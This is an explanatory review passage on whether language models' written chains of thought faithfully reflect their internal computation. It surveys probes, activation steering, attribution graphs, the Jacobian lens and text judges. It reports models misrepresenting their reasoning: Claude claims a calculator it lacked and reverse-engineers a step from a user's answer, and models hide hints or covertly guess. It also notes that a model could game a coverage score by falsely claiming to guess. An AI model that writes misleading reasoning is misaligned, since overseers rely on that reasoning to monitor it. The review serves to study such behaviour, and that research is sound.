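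Researchers can also use less disruptive tests, such as sampling many continuations from each step to see how much that step matters, or reading an early answer from the model's activations. But the choice of test affects the result. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) uses Lanham and colleagues' tests to compare languages, and some of its estimates are positive when the chain is cut short but negative when filler replaces it.

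### Can the words mean something else to the model?

Even when the answer depends on the chain, a reader may misunderstand what the chain means. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. The person needs the notes to make progress, but might write them in a private code.

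Their example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get the next number, we pair the first number with the last, the second with the second-to-last and so on, multiply each pair and add the results, so 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. Now imagine a program that adds 10 to every number before writing it down, so its notes are 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. At each step it subtracts 10 from the numbers in its notes and works out the next Catalan number. At the last step it reports the result, 42, without adding 10.

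This program depends completely on its notes. If we change the 24 to 25, it will read the last number as 15 and answer 44. A test of necessity would correctly show that the notes matter, but someone who read them literally would think the program was working with different numbers. Levy and colleagues argue that a phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" could likewise be a code for something unrelated to reconsidering.

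This proves that we can misread the text even when the answer depends on it, but it doesn't show that language models use such codes. Levy and colleagues suggest a reason to doubt that they do. Models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may be inclined to use words with their normal meanings. A private code would also take extra computation to write and read.

Some experimental evidence supports this reply. Lanham and colleagues' rewording test would probably have disrupted a code based on word choice or punctuation, but it wouldn't detect the Catalan code, because a faithful paraphrase would keep the numbers the same. Xin's experiment comes closer because it changed the content and compared the model's answer with the one the new content should produce. The larger models nearly always gave the answer that follows from the ordinary meaning of the altered line.

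That makes a private code unlikely for box swaps, at least in the models Xin tested. It is weaker evidence about phrases like "I need to reconsider", because nobody can calculate how such a phrase should change the answer. Levy and colleagues also point out that some training methods reward only the final answer, so the reward doesn't require the words before it to keep their usual meaning.

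## What do a model's internal states show about its written reasoning?

Editing a chain of thought shows whether the answer depends on the words, but not what the model had worked out before writing them. Researchers with a copy of the model can look for this in the numbers it computes as it writes.

### Activations and probes

A transformer's activations are the lists of numbers it passes from layer to layer, and they can contain information that never appears in the text it writes. In the multiple-choice version of the baker's problem, a model that already favours 52 and one that has no answer yet might both begin "The baker fills 6 trays", but their activations should differ.

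Nobody can interpret these lists by eye, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's answer from them. They have the model answer many questions, save its activations, and label each set with the answer the model eventually gave. The probe learns which patterns go with which answers and is then tested on new questions. If it predicts 52 from the activations after the model's first sentence, they already contain information that points to 52, even though the text so far doesn't.

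### When the answer becomes readable

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared when a model's answer becomes readable in its activations with when the text discloses it. They studied two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond usually take several steps. At each point in a chain, the researchers predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

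- **Probe:** a classifier reads the activations of all the tokens so far.
- **Forced answer:** the researchers cut the chain short and make the model pick a letter immediately, as in Lanham and colleagues' truncation test.
- **Judge:** Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the question and the chain so far, then names the answer the model is heading towards or abstains.

A prediction counted as right if it matched the model's final answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

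On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the chain, while the judge reached similar accuracy only later. For example, when R1 was asked to explain the term "New World Order", the probe predicted the final answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. On GPQA, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved gradually.

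The probe had to combine information from many tokens. A version that read one token at a time predicted R1's MMLU answers 32% of the time, averaged over the whole chain, compared with 88% for the version that learned which tokens to weight most heavily. When Boppana and colleagues trained the probe on random labels, its accuracy fell to 28%. They concluded from this that the probe was reading an answer already present rather than solving the questions itself. This is weak evidence, because even a probe that could solve the questions would have nothing to learn from random labels. The forced answers are better evidence because they come from the model itself.

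### What the gap measures

To quantify the difference, Boppana and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the course of the chain and averaged the difference between the curves' slopes. For example, if the judge's accuracy rises from 20% to 95% over a chain while the probe's rises from 80% to 95%, the judge gains 75 points and the probe 15. The average difference in slope is then 0.60, counting the whole chain as one unit. A value near zero means both methods improved at about the same rate.

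| Model and questions | Probe against judge | Forced answer against judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For R1, the text and the activations advanced together on the hard questions but not on the easy ones. The contrast is much weaker for gpt-oss-120b, whose gap on GPQA is still about half its gap on MMLU. The probe may partly explain this, because the researchers trained it on MMLU and it transferred less well to GPQA for gpt-oss-120b (51% accuracy) than for R1 (68%). But the forced answers need no training and show a similar gap.

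Because the measure compares slopes, it would also be zero if the probe stayed 20 points ahead of the judge throughout. R1's value of 0.012 therefore doesn't mean that its text contained everything readable in its activations.

The gap shows how long the text goes without revealing an answer that the model would already give. It doesn't mean that Gemini was a weak judge. Gemini was instructed not to solve the question, to treat a discussion of the options as neutral, and to abstain until the text leaned towards one of them. Without those rules, it could probably have guessed many of the recall answers straight away.

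Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative", but a model can have a likely answer and still have reason to check it. In another example, R1 had to predict the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 wrote that the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to the right answer.

### Larger models, second thoughts and early stopping

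The researchers also tested four smaller models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, distilled from R1 (trained on its outputs). On MMLU, probes tended to detect the final answer earlier in larger models. The probe for the 1.5-billion-parameter model started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain, while results for the three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters differed little. In the first half, the gap between probe and judge was smaller for the smaller models. This fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that a larger model can answer more of the easy questions without its chain. GPQA was too difficult for the small models to allow a useful comparison.

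Phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" seem to show that a model is in doubt. Boppana and colleagues found that such changes of course were only about twice as common in R1's less confident MMLU chains, with 4.5 per 100 steps compared with 2.0 in the confident ones. They counted a chain as confident if the probe started at 90% or more and never fell below that, which was true of 215 of the 522 chains. These results are less clear-cut than the claim in their abstract, where they state that such moments occur almost exclusively in responses where the probe shows large shifts.

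The timing of reconsiderations was inconsistent too. On MMLU, but not on GPQA, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's confidence as at other times. The pattern for gpt-oss-120b also varied between question sets, and the results changed substantially with the size of the window and the shift. A reader therefore can't infer from "let me reconsider" that the favoured answer has just changed.

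A developer could use the probe to stop a model once its answer is unlikely to change. Stopping R1 at 95% confidence on MMLU saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% and also kept 97%. The abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, and the 30% is hard to reconcile with the 50%. Most of the text after those stopping points did little for accuracy, but some of it mattered. In the Python example, stopping at 90% would have produced the wrong answer.

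### Is a readable answer a decision?

Information can be present in a model's activations without controlling what the model does. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying models' internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to be careful about what they infer from the presence of such information.

A probe may, for instance, be detecting the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. They applied two probes at the token just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, in chains that hadn't yet named the right one. One predicted the next candidate named with 96.6% accuracy, where chance was 23.4%. The other predicted the final answer with 22.1% accuracy, where chance was 18.6%. As the model wrote its conclusion,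 probe accuracy on the final answer rose from 18% sixteen tokens before the answer to 86% one token before it.

A high reading just before the answer appears is therefore poor evidence of an earlier decision. But this doesn't explain the early readings in *Reasoning Theater*, because on the puzzles the probe could not predict the final answer above chance before the chain began. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU, using a probe that read the whole chain so far, the result was reversed. After adjusting for chance, the probe predicted the final answer about 40 points more accurately than it predicted the next candidate mentioned. The model, task and type of probe all changed between the two experiments, so nobody knows which caused the reversal.

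An answer read from a model's internal states may also differ from the one the model would give if it stopped reasoning at that point. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to *Reasoning Theater*. In its experiments on arithmetic with carried digits, researchers asked the model directly for its answer at different points in the chain. The answer changed considerably and usually became reliably correct only near the end. The objection is weaker for MMLU, where answers forced early in the chain also matched the final answer.

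Some decisions are hard to predict from a model's internal states early in its reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that can either act or abstain, and scores its probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Three-quarters of the way through the chain, the probe's AUC was only 0.64 to 0.68, about the same as a classifier that read only text. It reached 0.976 at the end of the chain, but by then the probe may have been reading information the model had copied from its own explanation.

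### Changing the activations

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe reads from its activations by changing those activations and seeing whether the answer changes. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this on five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, using four kinds of yes-or-no question. They took the activations at the last token before the chain of thought, averaged them separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average. The difference is a direction in activation space from "no" to "yes".

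This direction predicted the final answer almost perfectly for questions about anachronisms and social norms (AUC of at least 0.988) and fairly well for questions about sports (0.81 to 0.96). It did worst on logic problems (0.69 to 0.88), the task where writing a chain of thought improved accuracy most.

Cox and colleagues then steered the model by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations at every token it wrote. This flipped answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size, and the written reasoning often changed to support the new answer. One question was whether it is plausible that Lionel Messi, a footballer, shot a free throw. Steered towards "yes", the model wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the free throw was plausible. In other cases, it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

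The results don't show that the model had fixed its answer in advance. The researchers steered the tokens of the final answer as well as those of the chain, so they may have changed the answer directly. They also replaced some chains with misleading ones. On the anachronism questions, this changed more than half of each model's answers, even though those answers could be read almost perfectly from the model's internal states beforehand. So the text can still change an answer that was readable before the model wrote anything.

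Evidence from reasoning models is mixed. Cox and colleagues tested one reasoning model and had some success reading its answer in advance but little success changing it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models' decisions about whether to call an external tool. A probe could sometimes read the decision before the first token of reasoning, and steering reversed it in 7 to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. When steering reversed the decision, the chain of thought often justified the new one.

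### Following a calculation through the model

Probes can detect an answer but don't show how the model produced it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced individual calculations inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable stand-in for parts of the model, made up of 30 million "features". Each feature is active on only a few inputs, and many correspond to something people can name, such as "the sum ends in 5". For a given prompt, the researchers graphed how the features influenced one another and the output. They then suppressed some of those features in the real model to check whether its output changed as predicted.

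When Claude added 36 and 59, the graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got this answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is valid, but it isn't how the model found the answer. Because Claude gave this explanation after answering, it shows that the model can describe its own arithmetic wrongly, but it doesn't show that a chain of thought written before the answer would also be wrong about how the model calculates.

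Lindsey and colleagues also studied three chains of thought that Claude wrote before its answer. In the first, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it used the square root of 64, as its text implied. In the second, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, but the method could have missed one.

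In the third, Claude needed the same cosine as an intermediate result, to multiply by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4 as the final answer. The graph showed Claude working backwards from that answer. It divided 4 by 5 and wrote the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the chain of thought ended at the new answer. Changing the suggestion in the square-root problem didn't change the answer.

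This is more direct evidence than a hint experiment, because it shows how the suggestion produced a particular false step. It is also much harder to get. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were selected from these successes. They also started with a good guess about what they would find, which someone auditing an unfamiliar chain wouldn't have. These cases prove that such backward reasoning happens but don't show how common it is.

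### Translating activations into words

An ordinary probe answers only the question its trainers had in mind. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which instead turns an activation into a list of words. For each layer, the lens has a matrix that estimates how a small change in that layer's activations would affect the final layer, at the same token and later ones. In the notation of a later paper on unfaithful reasoning, Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, the matrix for layer ℓ is

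J(ℓ) = the average of Σ ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), summed over t′ ≥ t,

where h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, L is the last layer, and the average runs over many ordinary texts. Multiplying an activation by this matrix converts it into the form that the last layer uses, and the model's own output step then turns it into a ranking of words. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a mathematical analysis of the lens, describes the top words as what the activation is disposed to say across contexts. While a model reads the baker's problem, for instance, the lens might list "72" at a middle layer before the model has written that number.

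According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues found a continuous band of middle layers where the lists make sense to people. Researchers can also change what the model does by adding, removing or swapping the directions in that band's activations that correspond to particular words. The "global workspace" in the title of Gurnee and colleagues' paper is a cognitive science term for a shared store that makes information available to many mental processes at once.

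The lens is approximate because it averages over many texts and treats the model's later layers as linear. In an independent test, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the lens to predict whether a model would write a special marker. The readout taken from Anthropic's work did little better than guessing, with a median AUC of 0.531 over four sets of prompts. A readout with a longer word list reached 0.717.

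### Using the lens to detect unfaithful chains

Wang and colleagues built a detector, VERITAS, on the Jacobian lens. It works in four steps:

1. Run pairs of chains through a model, one faithful and one unfaithful answer to the same question, and record the activations at the ends of sentences and clauses.
2. Divide each chain into five equal parts, and average the difference between faithful and unfaithful chains for every part and layer.
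3. Use the lens to find the words that best match these differences. Words such as "text", "provided" and "assess" pointed towards faithful chains.
4. Measure how strongly a new chain's activations match those words, where they match and how the match changes, then have a simple classifier give a verdict.

The researchers tested it on five sets of chains that already had labels. In one, BonaFide, every chain follows a misleading hint and counts as faithful if it acknowledges the hint. In the other four, experts had labelled each chain. These are average balanced accuracies over the five sets, mostly calculated from the paper's detailed results, for the two models that read the chains:

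| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| VERITAS | 74.9% | 73.7% |
| Tracking the answer's probability along the chain | 65.5% | 61.1% |
| Ordinary probe on the last token | 63.7% | 64.4% |
| Cutting the chain short | 60.7% | 56.4% |
| Small language model judging the text | 57.5% | 50.2% |

VERITAS did best in both columns, but its accuracy ranged from 62% on biomedical questions to 88% on BonaFide. Wang and colleagues report a 16.0% gain over ordinary probes, which is a relative gain and amounts to about 10 points. They also report a 28.4% gain over the judge, but their detailed results give about 20 points, or a relative gain of 38%.

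The comparison also favours VERITAS, because the researchers chose its best-scoring combination of measurements for each test but didn't search for the best layer for the ordinary probes. The judges were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with their reasoning mode off and no training on labelled examples, so their scores are weak evidence of what a frontier model could do by reading the text.

VERITAS kept 88 to 90% of its balanced accuracy when it was trained on one set of expert-labelled chains and tested on another without retraining. That percentage overstates how well it transfers, because guessing already gives 50%. For example, a balanced accuracy of 72% would fall to about 64%, losing more than a third of the advantage over guessing.

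The bigger problem is that VERITAS uses activations from models reading finished text. Other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote most of the chains, and Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B only read them. Those activations can show how another model processes a chain, but they contain no direct trace of the computation that produced it.

Reading the generator's own activations requires a copy of its parameters. Boppana and colleagues had the parameters because R1 and gpt-oss-120b are open, and Lindsey and colleagues could study Claude because they worked at Anthropic. An outside evaluator of a closed model needs the developer's cooperation. Without access, the evaluator can run the text through an open model, as Wang and colleagues did, but must then infer faithfulness from the text.

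## Can a judge tell from the text whether the reasoning is faithful?

Most people who evaluate a closed model can see only its text. They might check whether a chain of thought mentions a particular influence, such as the professor's opinion in the baker's problem. They might also judge whether the whole chain is faithful, or try to identify the steps that moved the model towards its answer. These tasks need separate tests because researchers can be much surer of the correct verdict in some than in others.

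### Does the chain admit the influence?

Checking for an admission looks like the easiest task, since in a hint experiment the judge knows what the hint was. But someone still has to decide what counts as an admission. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, went back to the 10,276 answers that hints had swayed in the experiment with twelve open models, and scored the same chains of thought in three ways:

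- **Word search:** a program looks for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested" or "according to the metadata".
- **Word search plus panel:** where the program finds nothing, three language models read the chain and vote.
- **Claude Sonnet 4:** a single judge decides whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

The word search counted 74.4% of the chains as faithful, the word search plus panel 82.6%, and Claude 69.7%. The panel could only add to what the word search had already accepted, so its rate was bound to be at least as high. This table compares it with Claude for each hint:

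| Hint | Word search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
| Unauthorized access | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| All cases | 82.6% | 69.7% | 0.28 |

On the professor hint, the two methods gave the same verdict 56.5% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 54% agreement, given how often each method accepted a chain, so kappa is close to zero. The panel method accepted 883 chains that Claude rejected, while Claude accepted only 2 that the panel method rejected.

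The overall rates are much closer for the grader hint, only 2.9 points apart, but the two methods still disagreed on 19% of the chains. The panel method accepted 313 chains that Claude rejected, and Claude accepted 230 that the panel method rejected. Two judges can therefore produce nearly the same overall rate for a model and still be of little help in assessing a particular chain.

#### Mention and dependence

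Suppose the professor's opinion changes a model's answer from 52 to 62, and the model writes: "The professor says 62. Working it out for myself, 6 × 12 = 72 and 72 − 10 = 62, so I agree." The word search would accept this chain because it mentions the professor. Claude would probably reject it because the text presents 62 as the result of the model's own calculation. Young found this pattern common with the professor hint, and calls the first standard *mention* and the second *dependence*.

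Young considers both standards defensible, and which one is better depends on what the reader needs. A mention of the professor is enough to alert someone monitoring a model, who can then investigate the professor's role. Someone who wants a true account of how the model reached its answer needs more, and this chain gives a false account. The answer changed when the professor's opinion was added, so unless that happened by chance, the model didn't work it out entirely on its own. Claude's rejection is therefore right by the standard of dependence, though Claude may have rejected the chain because it believed the model's false claim of independence.

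The choice of method also changes which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve by the panel method (98.9%) but seventh according to Claude (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think goes from ninth (71.9%) to third (81.0%). The two rankings have a correlation of 0.67, but this estimate is uncertain with only twelve models (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.90). DeepSeek-R1's score drops from 94.8% to 74.8%, although the model, questions and hints are the same.

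The difference between mention and dependence doesn't explain all of this. The panel saw only 4,000 characters of each chain, so it may have missed admissions in long ones. Claude was the more lenient judge for the metadata hint. In Young's example, it took a vague phrase about the "expected format" as a reference to the metadata, which may or may not have been correct. Young's breakdown of the word search by hint also implies an overall rate of about 82%, but the reported rate is 74.4%. No person labelled any of the chains, so we can't tell how often each method failed by its own standard.

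Young concludes that faithfulness isn't an objective, measurable property of a model, and recommends reporting a range of rates from several classifiers. That goes further than the results require. There is a right answer to whether a chain mentions the professor, and usually to whether it presents the professor's opinion as a reason. A range that mixes the answers to both questions is less useful than a good answer to either. The study does show that we shouldn't compare acknowledgement rates from papers that used different judges.

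### Is the whole chain faithful?

Outside an experiment, nobody tells the judge which influence to look for. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025 preprint, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026) tests judges on this harder task. They see only a question and a chain of thought, and must decide whether the chain is faithful.

In one paper, four models answered 378 questions on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine, and two experts labelled over 1,000 of the resulting chains for faithfulness. By the paper's counts, the experts called about a third of the chains unfaithful, including 23% of those with a correct answer and 52% of those with a wrong one.

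The researchers compared eleven ways of detecting the unfaithful chains, two of which were simple baselines. The table shows F1 scores for finding unfaithful chains (the usual F1, not the balanced version), averaged over the four subjects from the paper's detailed results. The columns are the models that wrote the chains:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
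| Judge asked about faithfulness | 74 | 71 | 57 | 47 |
| Judge asked about errors in each step | 67 | 62 | 51 | 39 |
| Insert mistakes | 57 | 47 | 35 | 40 |
| Cut the chain short | 51 | 40 | 27 | 46 |
| Reword steps | 45 | 33 | 41 | 39 |
| Remove steps | 40 | 34 | 31 | 40 |
| Shuffle the answer options | 36 | 40 | 34 | 25 |
| Track the answer's probability along the chain | 51 | 43 | – | – |
| Measure how much each step reduces uncertainty | 30 | 45 | – | – |
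| Perplexity (how predictable the wording is) | 37 | 37 | – | – |
| Random guessing | 40 | 40 | 26 | 23 |

The judge asked about faithfulness had the highest average accuracy for all four generators. Several of the other methods barely beat guessing, and some did worse. The judge's first place should be fairly reliable, but the reported accuracies can't all have come from the same number of chains, so the methods may not have been tested on exactly the same ones.

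The judge scored lower on chains from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign that more capable models write more deceptive chains. Some of the drop comes from having fewer unfaithful chains to find, which tends to lower F1 and also lowers the score for random guessing. Kappa, which corrects for chance, gives mixed results. On the logic questions, the judge's kappa was 0.59 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.30 for Gemini, compared with 0.46 and 0.47 for the two small open models. On algebra, it was about 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.45 for Gemini, well below the 0.63 and 0.67 for the small models.

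#### How could the annotators know?

The experts could not see the computation behind any of these chains. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal reasoning is unobservable, so they used visible signs in the text instead. Some signs suggest "post-hoc reasoning", where the model seems to justify an answer it had already chosen. The others are gaps, contradictions and irrelevant steps. The most common sign was a skipped step, which accounted for about a quarter of the unfaithful chains. In just under a fifth, the model explained its chosen option much more fully than the other options.

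None of these signs shows for certain how the model got its answer. "72 − 20 = 52" skips a step of the baker's problem, but the model may well have multiplied 6 by 12 internally and then written down the rest faithfully. "6 × 12 = 72. 72 − 20 = 52" has none of these signs, even if the model copied 52 from an answer key. An annotator who relied on the signs would probably choose the wrong label in both cases.

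The published examples don't inspire much confidence in the experts' labels either. In one, the model was asked what "coma" originally stood for. It traced the word to the Greek for deep sleep, concluded that it never stood for a phrase, and picked the correct option. The experts labelled the chain unfaithful for overturning its earlier reasoning without explanation, but the printed steps don't seem to contain any such reversal. In another example, the only recorded reason is that the model "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning".

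The two experts' labels agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.81 to 0.97 depending on the subject, but they reached that agreement after discussing their disagreements and discarding the cases they couldn't resolve. Two people can also agree about how a text looks without either of them knowing what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings of faithfulness fully applies here, because the labels measure how convincing an explanation is and, to a large extent, its validity and coverage.

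A high detection score therefore shows that a judge reads a chain the way the experts did, since the prompt for judging faithfulness described much the same signs that the experts looked for. Tests that insert mistakes or remove steps measure whether the answer depends on the chain. When their results differ from the experts' verdicts, the tests may be right. VERITAS, the detector that reads activations, has the same problem wherever its developers trained it on experts' labels, because it learns to predict the experts' verdicts.

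Researchers can get better labels when they control what the model knows. METR did this with problems that a model couldn't solve without a clue, and its judge, o3, caught nearly all the runs that used one. But those problems were hard, and a model struggles to write convincing working for an answer it couldn't have found itself. Any model can write convincing working for 52 on the baker's problem, so a judge can't rely on weak working to spot a copied answer there.

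### Scoring the text without claiming faithfulness

Emmons and colleagues avoid the problem of labels by asking less of the judge. Their scores for coverage and legibility (whether the person who asked the question could follow the chain) describe only the text. Their prompt explains the two scores with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 3 and 4, so that its longest side is 5:

| Chain of thought | Legibility | Coverage |
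|---|---|---|
| Full derivation in English | 4 | 4 |
| Full derivation in German, for a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5." | 4 | 2 |
| Full derivation, followed by a bogus theorem that gives 2.92 | 4 | 4 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |

The fourth chain gets full marks even though it ends by contradicting the final answer of 5. Emmons and colleagues want to know whether a monitor could find the necessary reasoning somewhere in the text, so they don't deduct marks for incorrect steps. They also give full marks for coverage when the model admits in its chain to guessing on a multiple-choice question. A model could exploit this by working out the answer without writing down its reasoning and then claiming to have guessed, so they recommend checking that such claims are rare.

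To test the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the researchers first wrote damaged versions of a solution to a chemistry problem and refined the prompt until the scores matched what they expected. They then damaged a larger set of chains automatically. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language lowered legibility scores to between 0 and 50% of the maximum, and removing an important step or random paragraphs lowered coverage scores. In the C²-Faith tests, which used the same coverage scale, deleting steps hardly changed the judges' scores, so this sensitivity may depend on the judge or on the kind of reasoning.

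Emmons and colleagues then scored five reasoning models on difficult questions, counting only the ones that each model answered correctly:

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, most scores were similar, though Qwen3's legibility fell to 93.6%. In the few low-scoring cases, Qwen3 sometimes appeared to guess at a crucial step and hide the guess, and gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave a solution that did not appear in its chain. A reader can act on these signs without knowing the model's internal states.

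High scores are less informative. DeepSeek-R1 has a coverage score of 98%, yet it leaves out many of the hints that influence its answers. Both can be true because coverage measures whether the text includes the reasoning a reader needs to reach the answer, and a reader doesn't need the professor's opinion to follow a calculation. A model that copied 52 and then wrote out the correct working would get full marks on both scales.

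Emmons and colleagues try to narrow this gap by choosing questions that should be too hard to answer without written steps, but they don't report checking whether each model could have answered each question without them. As models improve, they may no longer need written steps to answer the same questions.

The coverage score also depends on how capable the judge is. Emmons and colleagues point out that the judge implicitly decides which steps are too obvious to write down. A stronger judge might therefore give full marks to a chain that a human reader can't follow. The scores are most useful to a developer who keeps the judge fixed and checks whether they drop between model versions.

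### Which steps moved the answer?

A complete and readable chain can still consist mostly of steps that made no difference to the outcome. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a step's importance by its *advantage*, a term from reinforcement learning. They take the chain up to a given step and have the model continue it many times. Then they add the step and do the same again. The advantage of the step is

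A = Q − V,

where V is the share of continuations that reach the model's original final answer without the step in place, and Q is the share that do so with it.

Suppose a small model that is unreliable at multiplication is starting the baker's problem. If 30 of 50 continuations sampled just before the line "6 × 12 = 72" reach 52, and 45 of 50 sampled just after it do, the advantage of that line is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. A step has a negative advantage if it makes the final answer less likely.

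In one of the paper's examples, a model working on a competition geometry problem checks its work twice. It first writes that there may be an error in the problem setup and that it will look again. Later, it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. The first check did not change the probability of reaching the final answer, which was correct. The second uncovered a wrong sign in A's coordinates and raised that probability from about 52% to about 94%, or from roughly 26 to 47 out of 50 continuations.

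Du and colleagues say that a reader can't tell from the text alone which of the two checks is more important. That is slightly too strong, because the second check tests a specific suspicion, and a careful reader might give it more weight. But many specific suspicions turn out to be wrong, and a reader couldn't tell from the wording that this one would be right.

#### Estimating advantage from 50 rollouts

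Fifty rollouts give only a rough estimate. If we compared each step only with the one before it, we could reliably detect only changes of about 28 percentage points or more when the probability is near 50%. Detecting a change of 10 points would take nearly 400 rollouts per step.

Du and colleagues therefore pool the rollouts from neighbouring steps. They assume that the probability of the final answer stays level between jumps, and they use a standard algorithm to find the jumps. They call a step *consequential* if they can attribute a jump to that step alone and are at least 95% sure that the jump is larger than 10 percentage points.

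This rule is cautious, so it misses some steps that matter. In simulations it detected 96% of 30-point jumps in probability, about three-quarters of 20-point jumps and about half of 15-point jumps. It can also wrongly attribute a gradual climb to a single step, as it did in 81% of simulated climbs spread over five steps. The researchers estimate that such climbs occur in 4 to 13% of real chains.

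Most of the chains came from three small models (Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters), with the long reasoning mode switched off. Each model answered 180 mathematics problems ten times. Only about 2% of the smallest model's steps were consequential. In its correct responses, the steps most likely to be consequential were those that expressed uncertainty or checked its work, though it wrote relatively few of them. In its wrong responses, the most likely were the steps that stated the final answer, which suggests that the model often made up the wrong answer at the last moment.

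#### What a low advantage means

A step can have no advantage and still be necessary. If a model always writes "6 × 12 = 72" after reading the baker's problem, the probability of 52 is already high, and writing the line doesn't change it. But the model may need that 72 to do the subtraction. Du and colleagues make the same point about evaluating a logical expression. Tests that cut or corrupt a chain are meant to detect that kind of dependence, while advantage identifies steps that helped decide the outcome when it was still open.

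The same distinction weakens one of the paper's conclusions. With reasoning mode on, 61% of the smallest model's responses were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards, up from 24%. Du and colleagues infer that the model has effectively solved such problems before the response begins. But each continuation from the first step includes all the later reasoning, so a model that reliably works through a problem line by line would also have a high probability of ending correctly from the start, even though it hadn't solved the problem yet.

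Measuring advantage adds to what the hint experiments show. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 anecdotes in which most people had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and added a cue suggesting the opposite. The model gave the verdict the cue suggested 95% of the time with the cue and 37% of the time without it. The share of chains with a consequential step was 58% without the cue and only 15% with it. In most cases the cue seems to have settled the verdict before the chain began. A chain can therefore mention an influence in a step that had no effect on the answer.

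### Can a judge pick out those steps?

Du and colleagues then tested whether a judge could find the consequential steps by reading the text. They prompted four open models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, to rate the advantage of each step. They also fine-tuned the same four models as critics, using most of the problems from five sets. They tested both the prompted models and the critics on the remaining problems and on a sixth set not used in training.

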